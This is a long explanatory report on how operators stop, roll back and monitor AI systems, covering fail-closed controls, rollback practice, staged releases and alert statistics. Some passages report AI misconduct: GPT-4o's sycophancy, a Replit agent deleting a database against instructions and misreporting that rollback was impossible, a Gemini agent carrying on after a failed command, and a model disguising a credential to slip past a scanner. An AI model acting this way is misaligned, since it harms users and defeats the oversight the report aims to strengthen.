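An operator who can't make the stop any faster may be able to slow the action down. Suppose the shop's payment service had held every refund above €100 for an hour before sending the money. The overpayments lasted 47 minutes, so none of the large wrong refunds would have left the shop's account before the operator took the agent offline, and staff could have cancelled them all. Customers owed a large refund would also have to wait an extra hour, but few would mind.

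The same approach works for a coding agent if the company keeps new code out of its software until the monitoring result arrives. It suits any action that can wait. An agent that dispatches ambulances or blocks a cyberattack can't hold its actions for an hour, so its operator needs either a much faster stop or strict limits on what the agent may do.

### When the stop itself breaks

OpenAI says it designed Control Room to keep running when other systems fail. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines follow the fail-closed rule and refuse all requests from jobs that need its permission until it is working again.

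The main argument for a fail-closed design is security. In a fail-open system, an attacker or an agent with enough access could keep a harmful job running by disabling the console, whereas in a fail-closed system that would stop the job. However, an attacker who took over the console unnoticed could use it to authorize anything. A fail-closed design also lets someone who only wants to disrupt the company stop all its work by attacking one system.

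An outage at OpenAI gives some idea of how much disruption that could mean for a public service. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* reports that one November 21, before Control Room existed, a large share of requests to the company failed for more than three and a half hours. At the worst point, 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. The cause was maintenance on a database behind the service that checks the identity of users and of OpenAI's own programs. This was an ordinary fault rather than a safety stop, but it had a similar effect to a fail-closed console because requests that depended on a central check could not go ahead without it.

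The database had two read replicas, copies that answer queries in place of the main database, and the same maintenance brought both down at once. Engineers tried to revive them and to start replacements in other regions, and eventually restored the service with two new replicas in the original region. A company that wants its stop to fail closed also needs spare copies, and it should avoid doing maintenance on all of them at the same time. With spare copies, the fail-closed rule takes effect less often, which makes the design much easier to tolerate.

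The choice between the two designs depends on which is likely to cost less. The faulty version 15 of the refund agent would lose the shop about €4,400 an hour by overpaying 40 refunds by €110 each. If pausing refunds for an hour costs €60 in staff time and apologies, failing closed is cheaper when there is more than about a 1.4% chance that the agent is misbehaving while the console is down (€60 divided by €4,400).

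On an ordinary day the chance may be lower than that, and the shop could reasonably let the agent run. On the day the shop installs a new version, the chance is probably higher, and the shop should fail closed. It should also fail closed if console faults and agent faults tend to happen together, as they would if one attacker caused both or the two programs shared a server. An average from quiet days would badly understate the chance in those cases.

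Failing closed is clearly right for OpenAI's research jobs. A stop delays experiments and leaves expensive chips idle, but no customer loses a service, whereas an unsupervised job might do harm outside the company. Failing closed is much harder to justify for a system that people need from minute to minute, unless there is a good fallback.

An operator can also combine the designs. If the shop's console failed, the risky payment tool could fail closed while the agent went on answering harmless questions about deliveries. Or the agent could run on the last permission it received for a fixed period, say ten minutes. That would keep it working through a brief fault but limit how long it could run unsupervised. The stored permissions in OpenAI's engines probably have a similar effect for up to 35 seconds.

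### Testing the whole path

Alex Goryachev writes on a personal blog that "a shutdown plan nobody has tested is a belief." Goryachev wants an organisation to be able to name the person who may stop an agent outside business hours and the date when someone last tried the process from end to end. Goryachev thinks most organisations that deploy agents could name a policy but not the date of a test.

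The simplest test is to time how long a harmless job takes to stop. Staff start a job that only requests model output, and they record the time of each reply. They then send the stop command and measure how long it takes for the replies to end. The longest time matters more than the average, so the test should cover difficult conditions, such as a very busy system or a model halfway through a long answer. Staff also need to switch off the console during some tests, because that is the only way to find out whether the system fails closed.

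A handful of successful tests is weak evidence. If 20 stops in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It takes about 300 consecutive successes to show with the same confidence that fewer than one stop in a hundred fails. Software can run that many tests in under two weeks by starting and stopping a dummy job every hour. The tests have to resemble real stops, however, because 300 successes with a tiny job may not predict how reliably the system can stop a training run spread over thousands of chips.

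Timing the stop command alone would probably have missed the September problem, in which the automatic stop did not follow the alert. In a full drill, staff therefore start by feeding the monitoring software a convincing but harmless imitation of bad behaviour, without warning the people on duty. They then record when the alert goes out, when someone responds, when the stop command reaches the system and when the last output appears. For the refund agent, the shop could set up a dummy customer who receives oversized refunds into an account that the shop owns. People can't do this every hour, but a few drills a year, including some at night and on weekends, would show which step takes longest.

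Drills also need repeating because systems change. Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls can weaken through a series of reasonable decisions, as staff grant exceptions to the rules, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review a growing volume of work with the same number of people. A new model can immediately create a gap in monitoring, because staff set up the monitoring for the old one. If the new model works twice as fast, a stop with the same measured time will let through four actions instead of two.

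Testing the stop on a registered job won't reveal jobs that are missing from the console. Before August 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every research job that used tools, because the company had concentrated on those it considered riskiest. It can also be unclear what a group of servers does. The July 2025 code change that made more ChatGPT searches fail went to servers that mainly managed low-priority work, but OpenAI reported that they also managed part of the public service.

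Staff can find unregistered jobs by comparing the console's list with an independent record of chip activity. If 1,000 chips are busy and the registered jobs account for 970, someone has to explain the other 30. Staff can also search servers for copies of the model's weights and confirm that every inference engine checks job identifiers with the console. If an engine rejects requests without a valid identifier, an unregistered job fails as soon as it requests output, which makes it easier to find. The remaining risk is that someone has installed an engine without this check, which would still run unregistered jobs.

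Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers regularly report how long they take to get from an alert to an intervention, how much of their AI use they monitor, and how many exceptions they have granted and how old these are. They suggest publishing only summary figures and giving an auditor the full data in confidence, because a detailed list of exceptions would show an attacker where the controls are weakest.

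## What does it take to return to the last known safe model?

Stopping the refund agent gives the shop time, but complaints keep arriving and the operator eventually has to run something. If the trouble began with an update, the obvious choice is the version that ran before it. The console may offer this rollback as a single button, but it works only if the shop has kept everything that made the earlier version behave as it did. Even then, the earlier version may no longer suit current conditions.

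### What to save

Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from outside its weights. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, engineers lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long waits made the program look frozen. On March 26, they released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn too, so the agent kept losing track of why it was doing things. On April 16, they added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the agent's code worse.

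Reinstalling older weights would not have fixed any of this. The changes also reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, which the company's own tests did not reproduce at first. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) cites similar findings that a new model version or new inference settings can disrupt previously stable behaviour.

The shop therefore has to save every part of the refund agent that affects its behavior. This includes the search index, a searchable copy of documents such as the returns policy, which the agent consults before it answers.

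| Part | What it affects in the refund agent | What can go wrong if the rollback leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model reads a complaint and chooses a step | The old instructions run on a model they were not written for |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | How the agent applies the returns policy | The agent goes on refunding whole orders |
| Inference settings | How long the model thinks and how much its answers vary | The old version makes hasty mistakes it never made before |
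| Safety filters | Which requests and replies the software blocks | Filters adjusted for the new model miss the old model's errors |
| Tool permissions | Which tools the agent can use, and up to what amount it can pay | The old version keeps a higher payment limit meant for the new one |
| Search index | Which documents the agent finds | The old version reads a page it misunderstands, or cannot read the index |
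| Software version | How the agent's steps reach the tools | The payment tool misreads the old version's requests |

These parts depend on each other, so they have to be saved together under one version number. Anthropic's engineers adjust Claude Code for each new model, since each model behaves slightly differently. An old prompt and a new model may work badly together even if each has passed its tests.

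A rollback should leave live business data unchanged. If the shop restored last week's order database along with version 14, it would lose a week of orders. Staff should decide before an emergency which files to restore, such as the agent's instructions, and which to keep current, such as the order database.

### Choosing, checking and switching

Under Statement 36 of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, agencies should have a rollout and rollback strategy that protects data from corruption. They should move traffic between versions in a controlled way, test a service before sending it any traffic, and have a way to return to the "last stable version". The standard leaves the details to each agency.

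The shop first has to choose which version to restore. This is usually the previous one, but the operator should check in the log that the trouble began with the update. If refunds were already slowly rising under version 14, the shop may have to go back to version 13.

Staff then check the target before customers reach it. The standard recommends startup and readiness probes, which automatically check that a program has started and can accept requests. These would catch a version 14 that crashes because somebody has since changed a password, but not one that overpays, because they don't check whether the agent's answers are right. So the shop should also give version 14 a few dozen test complaints, including some that version 15 got wrong, with the payment tool connected to a dummy account.

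The next step is to shift the traffic. A load balancer, a program that divides requests among servers, can send a tenth of customers to version 14 and then the rest. A gradual shift prevents a rush of requests from overwhelming servers that have just started, but it leaves the remaining customers on the faulty version for longer. If the shop moved its customers over evenly during an hour, version 15 would still handle about 20 of that hour's 40 refunds and overpay roughly €2,200. The shop can avoid this loss if it withdraws version 15's permission to pay before it begins the shift.

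A schedule meant for new releases is also too slow for a rollback. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes how Vercel, a web hosting company, can release a change to 5%, 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. A rollback on that schedule would leave some users on the faulty version for a day.

After the switch, the operator checks that every server, including the one behind the Belgian website, is running version 14 and that the next refunds match the returns policy. Staff should also block version 15, in case an automatic installer puts it back overnight.

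Finally, the shop's staff should copy all of version 15's parts and its session logs before anyone cleans up. They will need these to repair the fault and to find the customers it affected. A rollback that overwrites version 15 destroys the best evidence of what was wrong with it.

Under the Australian standard, agencies should automate the return to the last stable version for critical failures they have defined in advance, and people should analyse any other failure and decide what to do. Automatic rollback is already routine in some ordinary software. paddo reports that Stripe released its payment software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, although Stripe did not say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

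### The rollback that made things worse

Knight Capital's staff tried to undo an update on August 1, 2012, without first stopping the system. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's stock market regulator, reconstructs the morning in detail. The case concerns ordinary trading software rather than AI, but the same mistake is possible with any system that runs on several servers.

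Knight was preparing its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market, for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. The engineers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

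When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, a function that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and should stop once it has bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted those shares without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It eventually lost more than $460 million on the unwanted shares.

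Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which would have been a sensible rollback if that code had been the problem. But Power Peg was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers also began sending unwanted orders.

The old code had run for years without trouble only because no one sent it orders with that flag. By August 1 orders did carry the flag, so the old code was no longer safe. Testing it on one order from that morning, away from the market, would have revealed the danger.

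The order of the steps mattered even more. If Knight had disconnected the router first, a mistaken rollback would have lost it time and some business. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missed server. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg before trading opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on this warning because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

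### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback went far more smoothly, although it took about a day. An update had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, but also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

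The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

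OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT model update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback to the previous version. It took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day.

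So the update was fully in use for about three days before the rollback began, and removing it took another day. Most of the delay came from detecting the problem and deciding what to do, as it did in OpenAI's containment failure in September 2026. But the removal still took far longer than the 35 seconds in which Control Room can stop a research job, because refusing a job's requests is much easier than replacing a model that hundreds of millions of people are using.

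The prompt change was a good use of the waiting time because new instructions need no new weights, so staff can usually install them quickly. Instructions can discourage flattery, but they can't remove a tendency trained into the weights, which is why OpenAI still needed the old model. An operator who does the same should withdraw the temporary instructions when it restores the old model. Otherwise the old model will run with a prompt written to correct a different model, and nobody will have tested that combination.

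### How long "last known safe" stays true

The rollback removed the faulty update, but it did not establish that the earlier GPT-4o was safe. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so the earlier version had never passed one. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025, Altman and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The emails don't establish how common the problem was, but they are a reason to doubt that it began with the update in late April. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced.

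A model is called "last known safe" because it has passed its tests and has a clean record, but both depend on how thoroughly anyone has looked for errors. Suppose version 14 has issued 8,400 refunds without a serious error. We can then be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors is below about one in 2,800. Version 15 would have issued only 20 refunds in its first half hour, which would be weak evidence of safety even if all 20 were correct. Even version 14's record covers only refunds like the ones it has already handled.

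A console that labels a model "last known safe" too early can overwrite the version it would need to restore. Microsoft had this problem on October 29, 2025, with Azure Front Door, a network that delivers websites and other online services. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that the system released each new configuration in stages, checked the servers' health at every stage, and saved successful configurations as "last known good" for automatic rollbacks. That day a harmful configuration passed every check, spread around the world and became the last known good one before a delayed clean-up task crashed the servers.

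Microsoft has since changed how the servers process new configurations so that such faults show up within ten seconds. It also lengthened the waits between stages, so a change that once spread in 5 to 10 minutes took about 45. Staff can now return to any earlier saved configuration with one click, not just the newest. The shop could copy this by keeping its last three or four good versions and waiting a few days before adding another.

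The length of the wait should depend on how slowly faults can appear. Claude Code's memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a half-hour trial would have missed it. A fault in the refund agent's handling of Christmas gifts might not appear until January.

Even a version that was correctly labeled safe can become unsafe later. Customers may discover wording that tricks version 14 into paying, and share it while version 15 is in use. The shop may shorten its returns period from 30 days to 14, and version 14 would then approve refunds that are no longer due. To keep the label current, staff can rerun the latest tests on the stored version every month and after every important change. They should also add a test after each incident, which an older version may fail. A label such as "passed all 200 refund tests on November 3" is more useful to an operator than "safe",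 because it shows what staff tested and when.

A shop that rents its model can't store the weights, so it can only record which of the provider's models version 14 used. Once the provider retires that model, version 14 can't run, even if the shop has saved everything else. The provider may also change software that the shop relies on. For example, the three changes to Claude Code also affected the kit that Anthropic's customers use to build their own agents. A shop using this kit could have seen its agent get worse without changing anything itself.

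A shop can reduce this risk by renting a fixed version of a model, where the provider offers one, instead of using a name that always points to the newest version. It can note the fixed version's retirement date and test a replacement well before then. If it needs a fallback that the provider can't withdraw, it can keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own server, provided it also maintains and tests the software that runs the model.

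### When to repair forward

Sometimes it is better to repair the new version, which engineers call fixing forward, than to restore the old one. Anthropic did both in April 2026. It restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7 and removed the instruction about short answers on April 20, but it corrected the memory bug in a new release on April 10. A changed setting or an added instruction is easy to reverse. Correcting the bug rather than restoring the old version presumably let the company keep the saving it had wanted.

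Fixing forward may be the only option if the old version can't work with the current data. paddo gives the example of a program that reads a database column that has since been deleted. The usual precaution is to add the new column, let both versions work for a while, and delete the old column only when nobody expects to roll back. A company also can't roll back an app on its customers' phones, so it has to send out a corrected version or release risky features switched off.

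Fixing forward is also better if the old version has a worse fault. If version 15 had closed a gap that let customers see each other's addresses, returning to version 14 would replace an expensive problem with a possibly illegal one. The shop should then take the agent offline while it repairs version 15. However urgent the repair, the repaired agent is a new version and needs the same tests as any other, because a correction written in ten minutes and released untested may add a second fault.

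A rollback also gives up whatever the update improved. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured both the gains and the losses from model updates. They compared older and newer versions of freely downloadable models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Their main results, published in August 2026, cover five updates between fairly small models, tested on six standard question sets in multiple choice, mathematics and programming. They counted every question that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong.

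Such losses were common even when the new version was much better overall. On one multiple-choice test, the newer Gemma model scored 14 percentage points higher than its predecessor but missed about a quarter of the questions the older model had got right. Some of these were probably lucky guesses by the older model, which answered only 29% correctly.

Sheng and Lu then tried a partial rollback, sending the old model only the 10% of questions on which the new model seemed most likely to have lost a correct answer. They compared two ways of choosing those questions. One used the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. The other used how differently the two versions rated the same text. Choosing 10% at random would catch about 10% of the lost answers.

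| Update and task | Lost answers caught using confidence | Lost answers caught using the comparison | Change in overall score using the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, school mathematics | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming problems | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Sending a question to the old model can lose a correct answer, because the new model may have been right where the old one is wrong. In the mathematics case, the comparison recovered 12 of 45 lost answers, but the overall score fell by about four questions, so the switch must have lost around 16 correct answers. For the Llama models, it recovered eight and lost about eight. Only the Gemma case clearly gained, with five answers recovered and about two lost.

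A gain of three programming problems is too small to build a policy on, and Sheng and Lu chose the comparison for each case after they had seen the results. They also measured correct answers, which are only part of safety. Most organizations could not copy the method because it needs access to the internals of both models, which providers of rented models do not give.

The shop could send only part-order returns, which version 15 gets wrong, to version 14 and let version 15 handle the rest. This is worthwhile if version 14 is better at part-order returns, which staff can check by running both versions on the same hundred past complaints. The shop also needs a reliable way to recognise a part-order return. If the agent has to sort the complaints, it may misread the same ones that it overpays.

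### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring version 14 changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't undo what version 15 did. The 31 excessive refunds are still in customers' bank accounts, and any emails that version 15 sent are still in their inboxes. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that nobody can make an email unread once the wrong person has read it. Similarly, when OpenAI restored the earlier model, that did not reverse the decisions of people who had quit a job or stopped a treatment because GPT-4o encouraged them.

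Deleted data can be restored if somebody made a copy beforehand. Vanlightly describes two cases. In one, an agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a customer, despite an instruction to change nothing. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. In the other, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It moved the files one by one to a place that did not exist, and they were lost.

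Records that the faulty version wrote are harder to deal with because they can mislead the version that replaces it. Suppose version 15 stored a note that a customer "is owed the full €210". When the customer writes again, version 14 reads the note and pays the difference. Many agents keep such memories from one conversation to the next. OpenAI found cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general. The errors can also return much later if the shop trains version 16 on old conversations that include version 15's.

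Restoring the whole customer database to its state at nine o'clock would remove the false notes, but also every real order and change of address made since then. A log allows a more selective repair. If every record carries the number of the version that wrote it, staff can find version 15's notes and delete or correct only those. Vanlightly recommends techniques that databases already use, such as keeping old versions of data, adding corrections without overwriting the original entry, and making backups that the agent can't change.

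Vanlightly also recommends journaling, in which the system records each action before carrying it out. If an agent made a payment first and logged it afterwards, a halt between the two steps would leave a payment that nobody knew about. If the agent logs the payment first, the worst result is an entry for a payment that never happened, which staff can check against the bank statement.

Staged writes keep some mistakes from becoming permanent. The agent puts its change in a holding area, and a separate program applies it after a check or a delay. The one-hour hold on refunds above €100 works this way. The shop could also keep the agent's notes from each day separate until the evening, so that staff could discard that day's notes after a rollback. For deletions, the software can hide a file for 30 days before erasing it. The holding area has to be outside the agent's control, or a faulty agent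 could approve its own changes.

If an action has taken effect and can't be reversed, the shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one. For an overpayment, the shop might send a message that explains the mistake and asks the customer to return €110 or accept a deduction from the next refund. Some customers will refuse, so the shop should expect to recover only part of its €3,400. For a wrong email, the shop can only send a correction.

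Staff should write and test these corrections in advance, because a hurried one can cause more damage. If the program that requests repayment crashes halfway and somebody restarts it, it might send the first 15 customers a second request. Marking each case as settled prevents this. A person should also read the list before the messages go out, since a few of the 31 customers may really have returned their whole order.

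The agent that caused the damage is a poor choice for repairing it. When the Gemini user asked for the files back, the agent searched for them in the folder it had never created. An agent that is wrong about what it has done will base its repairs on the same error, so Vanlightly prefers separate recovery tools and people who can check what is really there. In the shop, someone in accounts would check the bank statement and the log while version 15 stays switched off.

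## Which signals should trigger a stop or a rollback?

In the refund example, the operator found the fault because the average refund had turned red on the dashboard. Many monitoring programs measure only how fast the servers reply and how many requests fail. Version 15 looked healthy on both measures all morning because it answered promptly and the payment service accepted every refund.

Speed and error rates show whether a server completed a request, but not whether the answer was right. Some faults even improve these figures, since an agent that skips a check replies sooner. User ratings can mislead in the same way, as they did with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

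### What each signal detects, and how late

A console can show six kinds of signal. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Signal | What it detects | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service faults | Crashes, slow replies, failed requests | Seconds to minutes | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Drift | A change in what customers send or what the model does | Minutes to days | Harm that was there from the start |
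| Failed safety tests | Bad answers of a known kind | None before release; afterwards, until the next test | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Alerts from a monitoring model | Suspicious sessions, including some new kinds | Seconds to an hour | Sessions that fool the monitor |
| User complaints | Harm that users notice and mind | Hours to weeks | Harm that users like or overlook |
| Outside reports | Harm that builds up slowly or appears elsewhere | Days to years | Whatever stays private |

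Service faults are the easiest problems to measure, so stop and rollback triggers tend to rely on them. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic checks that every change to Meta's software must pass during deployment. Each service starts with default checks on processor load, memory, crashes and errors. Its owners can add others, but most never changed the defaults. An AI team that did the same would be monitoring its machines but not its model's answers.

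Drift is a change in the pattern of inputs or outputs, such as a rise in the average refund, and it can have a harmless cause. Meta's engineers account for this by comparing machines that have the new version with similar machines that still have the old one. A product recall would raise refunds in both groups, so only a difference between them suggests that the update is the cause. If version 14 had kept serving half the shop's customers that Tuesday, the operator would have seen averages of €30 and €140 side by side.

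A failed safety test is strong evidence of a problem, because staff know the right answer in advance, but a pass is much weaker evidence of safety, as OpenAI found with its long-task model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a measure of known risks, for use alongside monitoring and adversarial audits, and raises the problem that a model may recognise a test. Repeating the tests after release is still worthwhile, particularly for a business that rents its model, because a sudden failure may be the first sign that the provider has changed something.

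A monitoring model can detect behavior that a fixed rule would miss. In a case OpenAI described in July 2026, a scanner blocked a model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran. Each step could pass a check that looks at one action at a time, so the monitor has to review the whole session.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitoring caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated every miss as low severity. One missed command would have killed every program the model was allowed to stop on its machine if the command had not timed out. Operators should be able to see the reasons for a severity rating, because the rating is also a judgement.

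Complaints can reveal problems that tests miss, as they did with Claude Code, but customers are quicker to report errors that hurt them than errors in their favor. A customer who receives €110 too much, for example, may never tell the shop.

Outside reports come from journalists, researchers, regulators and courts, and are usually the last signals to arrive. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that some harm comes from a system's behaviour over a long period rather than from any single use. They cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats with the teenager over months. Monitoring each chat separately could have badly underestimated the danger, whereas a count for each user across chats would have shown it growing.

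### Nine real alerts among a thousand

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitoring model catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day the operator gets nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alerts are real.

This follows from how rare the dangerous sessions are, and a better catch rate hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all ten, only ten of its 1,010 alerts would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as does running a second, more careful check on whatever the monitor flags.

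| Arrangement | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, 0.1% of harmless sessions flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| One monitor, 0.01% of harmless sessions flagged | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The 0.1% monitor, then a check that keeps 90% of real alerts and 1% of false ones | 8 | 10 | 45% |

The last row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both are versions of the same model, they may misread the same sessions, and the gain will be smaller. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes this sort of arrangement, with four automated stages before people respond.

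A single alert from the first monitor is enough to pause the session it came from. About 111 harmless sessions would pause for every dangerous one, which is reasonable if a pause lasts a few minutes and a dangerous session could do serious damage. Only one user in a thousand would notice a pause on a given day. Who reviews the pause should depend on the risk. OpenAI lets the user resume a long task after a false alarm, which works for an employee whose agent did more than it was asked to, but not for a user who is trying to misuse the model.

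The same alert can't justify stopping the service, because alerts would arrive every 86 seconds on average. If each one closed the service for ten minutes, it would hardly ever be open. A single alert can't justify a rollback either, even after someone has confirmed it. The service already had ten dangerous sessions a day before the update, so one confirmed case isn't evidence that the new version is worse.

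A change in the number of confirmed cases is better evidence. If staff normally confirm nine a day, chance alone would produce 18 or more on only about two days a year. An operator who sees 18 the day after an update has good reason to roll it back, after checking that the monitor wasn't also changed.

Some signals justify a bigger response on their own because they are almost never false. If a firewall record shows that a model in a sealed test environment has sent data to an outside address, the operator should stop the whole run and then investigate. The response should depend on how often the signal is wrong and how much harm could occur while someone checks.

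### How many requests reveal a small change

It takes a lot of data to justify a rollback on the grounds that an update has made a model slightly more harmful. Suppose the old version gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests and the new one to 0.2%. The rate has doubled, but in 1,000 requests that means, on average, two harmful answers instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance.

The usual formula for the number of requests needed from each version is:

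n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.001 and 0.002. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the versions were equally safe, the test would wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real doubling 80% of the time. Each version needs about 23,500 requests, which would produce roughly 24 harmful answers from the old version and 47 from the new.

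Those settings are conventional, and they are rather relaxed for safety work because the test would miss one in five real doublings. Raising the power to 90% takes about 31,500 requests per version.

The calculation also assumes that someone can tell exactly which answers are harmful. If the monitor from the previous example does the counting, its false alarms make the difference between the versions harder to detect. It would flag about 0.19% of the old version's answers and 0.28% of the new version's, and the test would need about 45,500 requests to each version.

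A large service can collect that many in hours or days, but the refund agent, at 40 refunds an hour split evenly between two versions, would need seven weeks of continuous operation to reach 23,500 each. Big changes need far less data, because the required sample falls with the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 1% takes only about 1,100 requests per version, and a jump in the average refund from €30 to €140 is obvious within a few dozen refunds at most. A small deployer should therefore watch for large changes in its own business figures and rely on tests, and on its provider, for rare harms.

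### Releasing to a small share first

A staged release limits the damage a new version can do while the operator collects data on it. The operator gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, compares it with the old one, and gives it to more users only if the metrics stay acceptable. Engineers call the first small group a canary.

If a service gets a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version, that version handles 10,000 a day and takes a little over two days to reach 23,500. If 0.2% of its answers are harmful, it gives about 47 harmful answers in that time. It would have given about 4,700 if it had been released to everyone at once.

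Meta releases new versions in phases, according to KL and colleagues. Each version runs first on a copy of the service that receives duplicates of real traffic, then on a few machines or in a small region, and then progressively more widely. Between phases, software runs checks and reports whether the version passed. If it failed, most of Meta's release systems return to the previous version, while some pause and call an engineer.

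The smallest phases catch what KL and colleagues call loud faults, such as crashes. Their example is the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, which a trial on the first few hundred machines would very likely have exposed. Slow faults appear only after hours of traffic. Meta therefore lets the owner of a check skip it in phases too small to support a conclusion, which avoids false alarms but also means that passing those phases proves little. A phase that lasts a few days also can't detect harm that takes months of conversation to develop.

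Repeatedly checking a release as data accumulate raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance for random variation to look significant. The 5% false-alarm rate applies only if the operator runs the test once, at the end. An operator who checks ten times, and rolls back the first time the difference seems significant, will reject a good version about 19% of the time.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of checks, which gives 0.5% for ten checks. This is stricter than necessary because successive checks share most of their data. Methods designed for repeated checks allow a threshold of about 1.1% at each of ten evenly spaced checks. With either correction, the operator needs more requests to detect the same change. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which covers upgrades to robots and other systems built from AI components, cites earlier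 systems that release updates to a growing share of users and use sequential tests of this kind.

Watching many indicators also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 unrelated indicators, each tested at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one turns red by accident. The operator can name one or two in advance as grounds for a rollback and treat the others as reasons to investigate. Tolerating more false alarms may also be sensible on a 1% release, since withdrawing the new version disrupts few people.

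### A rollout that reverses itself

Meta's advertising business has a system that carries out this sort of release with little supervision. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system removes features, which are inputs drawn from a person's past behaviour, from the models that rank adverts. Each model uses thousands of features, and storing and serving them all is expensive, but a model that suddenly loses one makes worse predictions.

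The system withdraws a feature gradually. Engineers first run a controlled trial to find a safe speed, normally 1% or 2% of coverage a day, so complete removal takes 50 to 100 days. The models train continuously on new data and adapt as the feature fades. The system tracks business results and a measure of how badly the predictions fit what people then do. If a figure crosses its limit, the system can pause or reverse the fading, and operators can also reverse it by hand. Reversal restores the feature at once, without retraining. By 2026 Meta had faded 275 features this way, and in its experiments gradual removal avoided 50–55% of the performance loss from abrupt removal.

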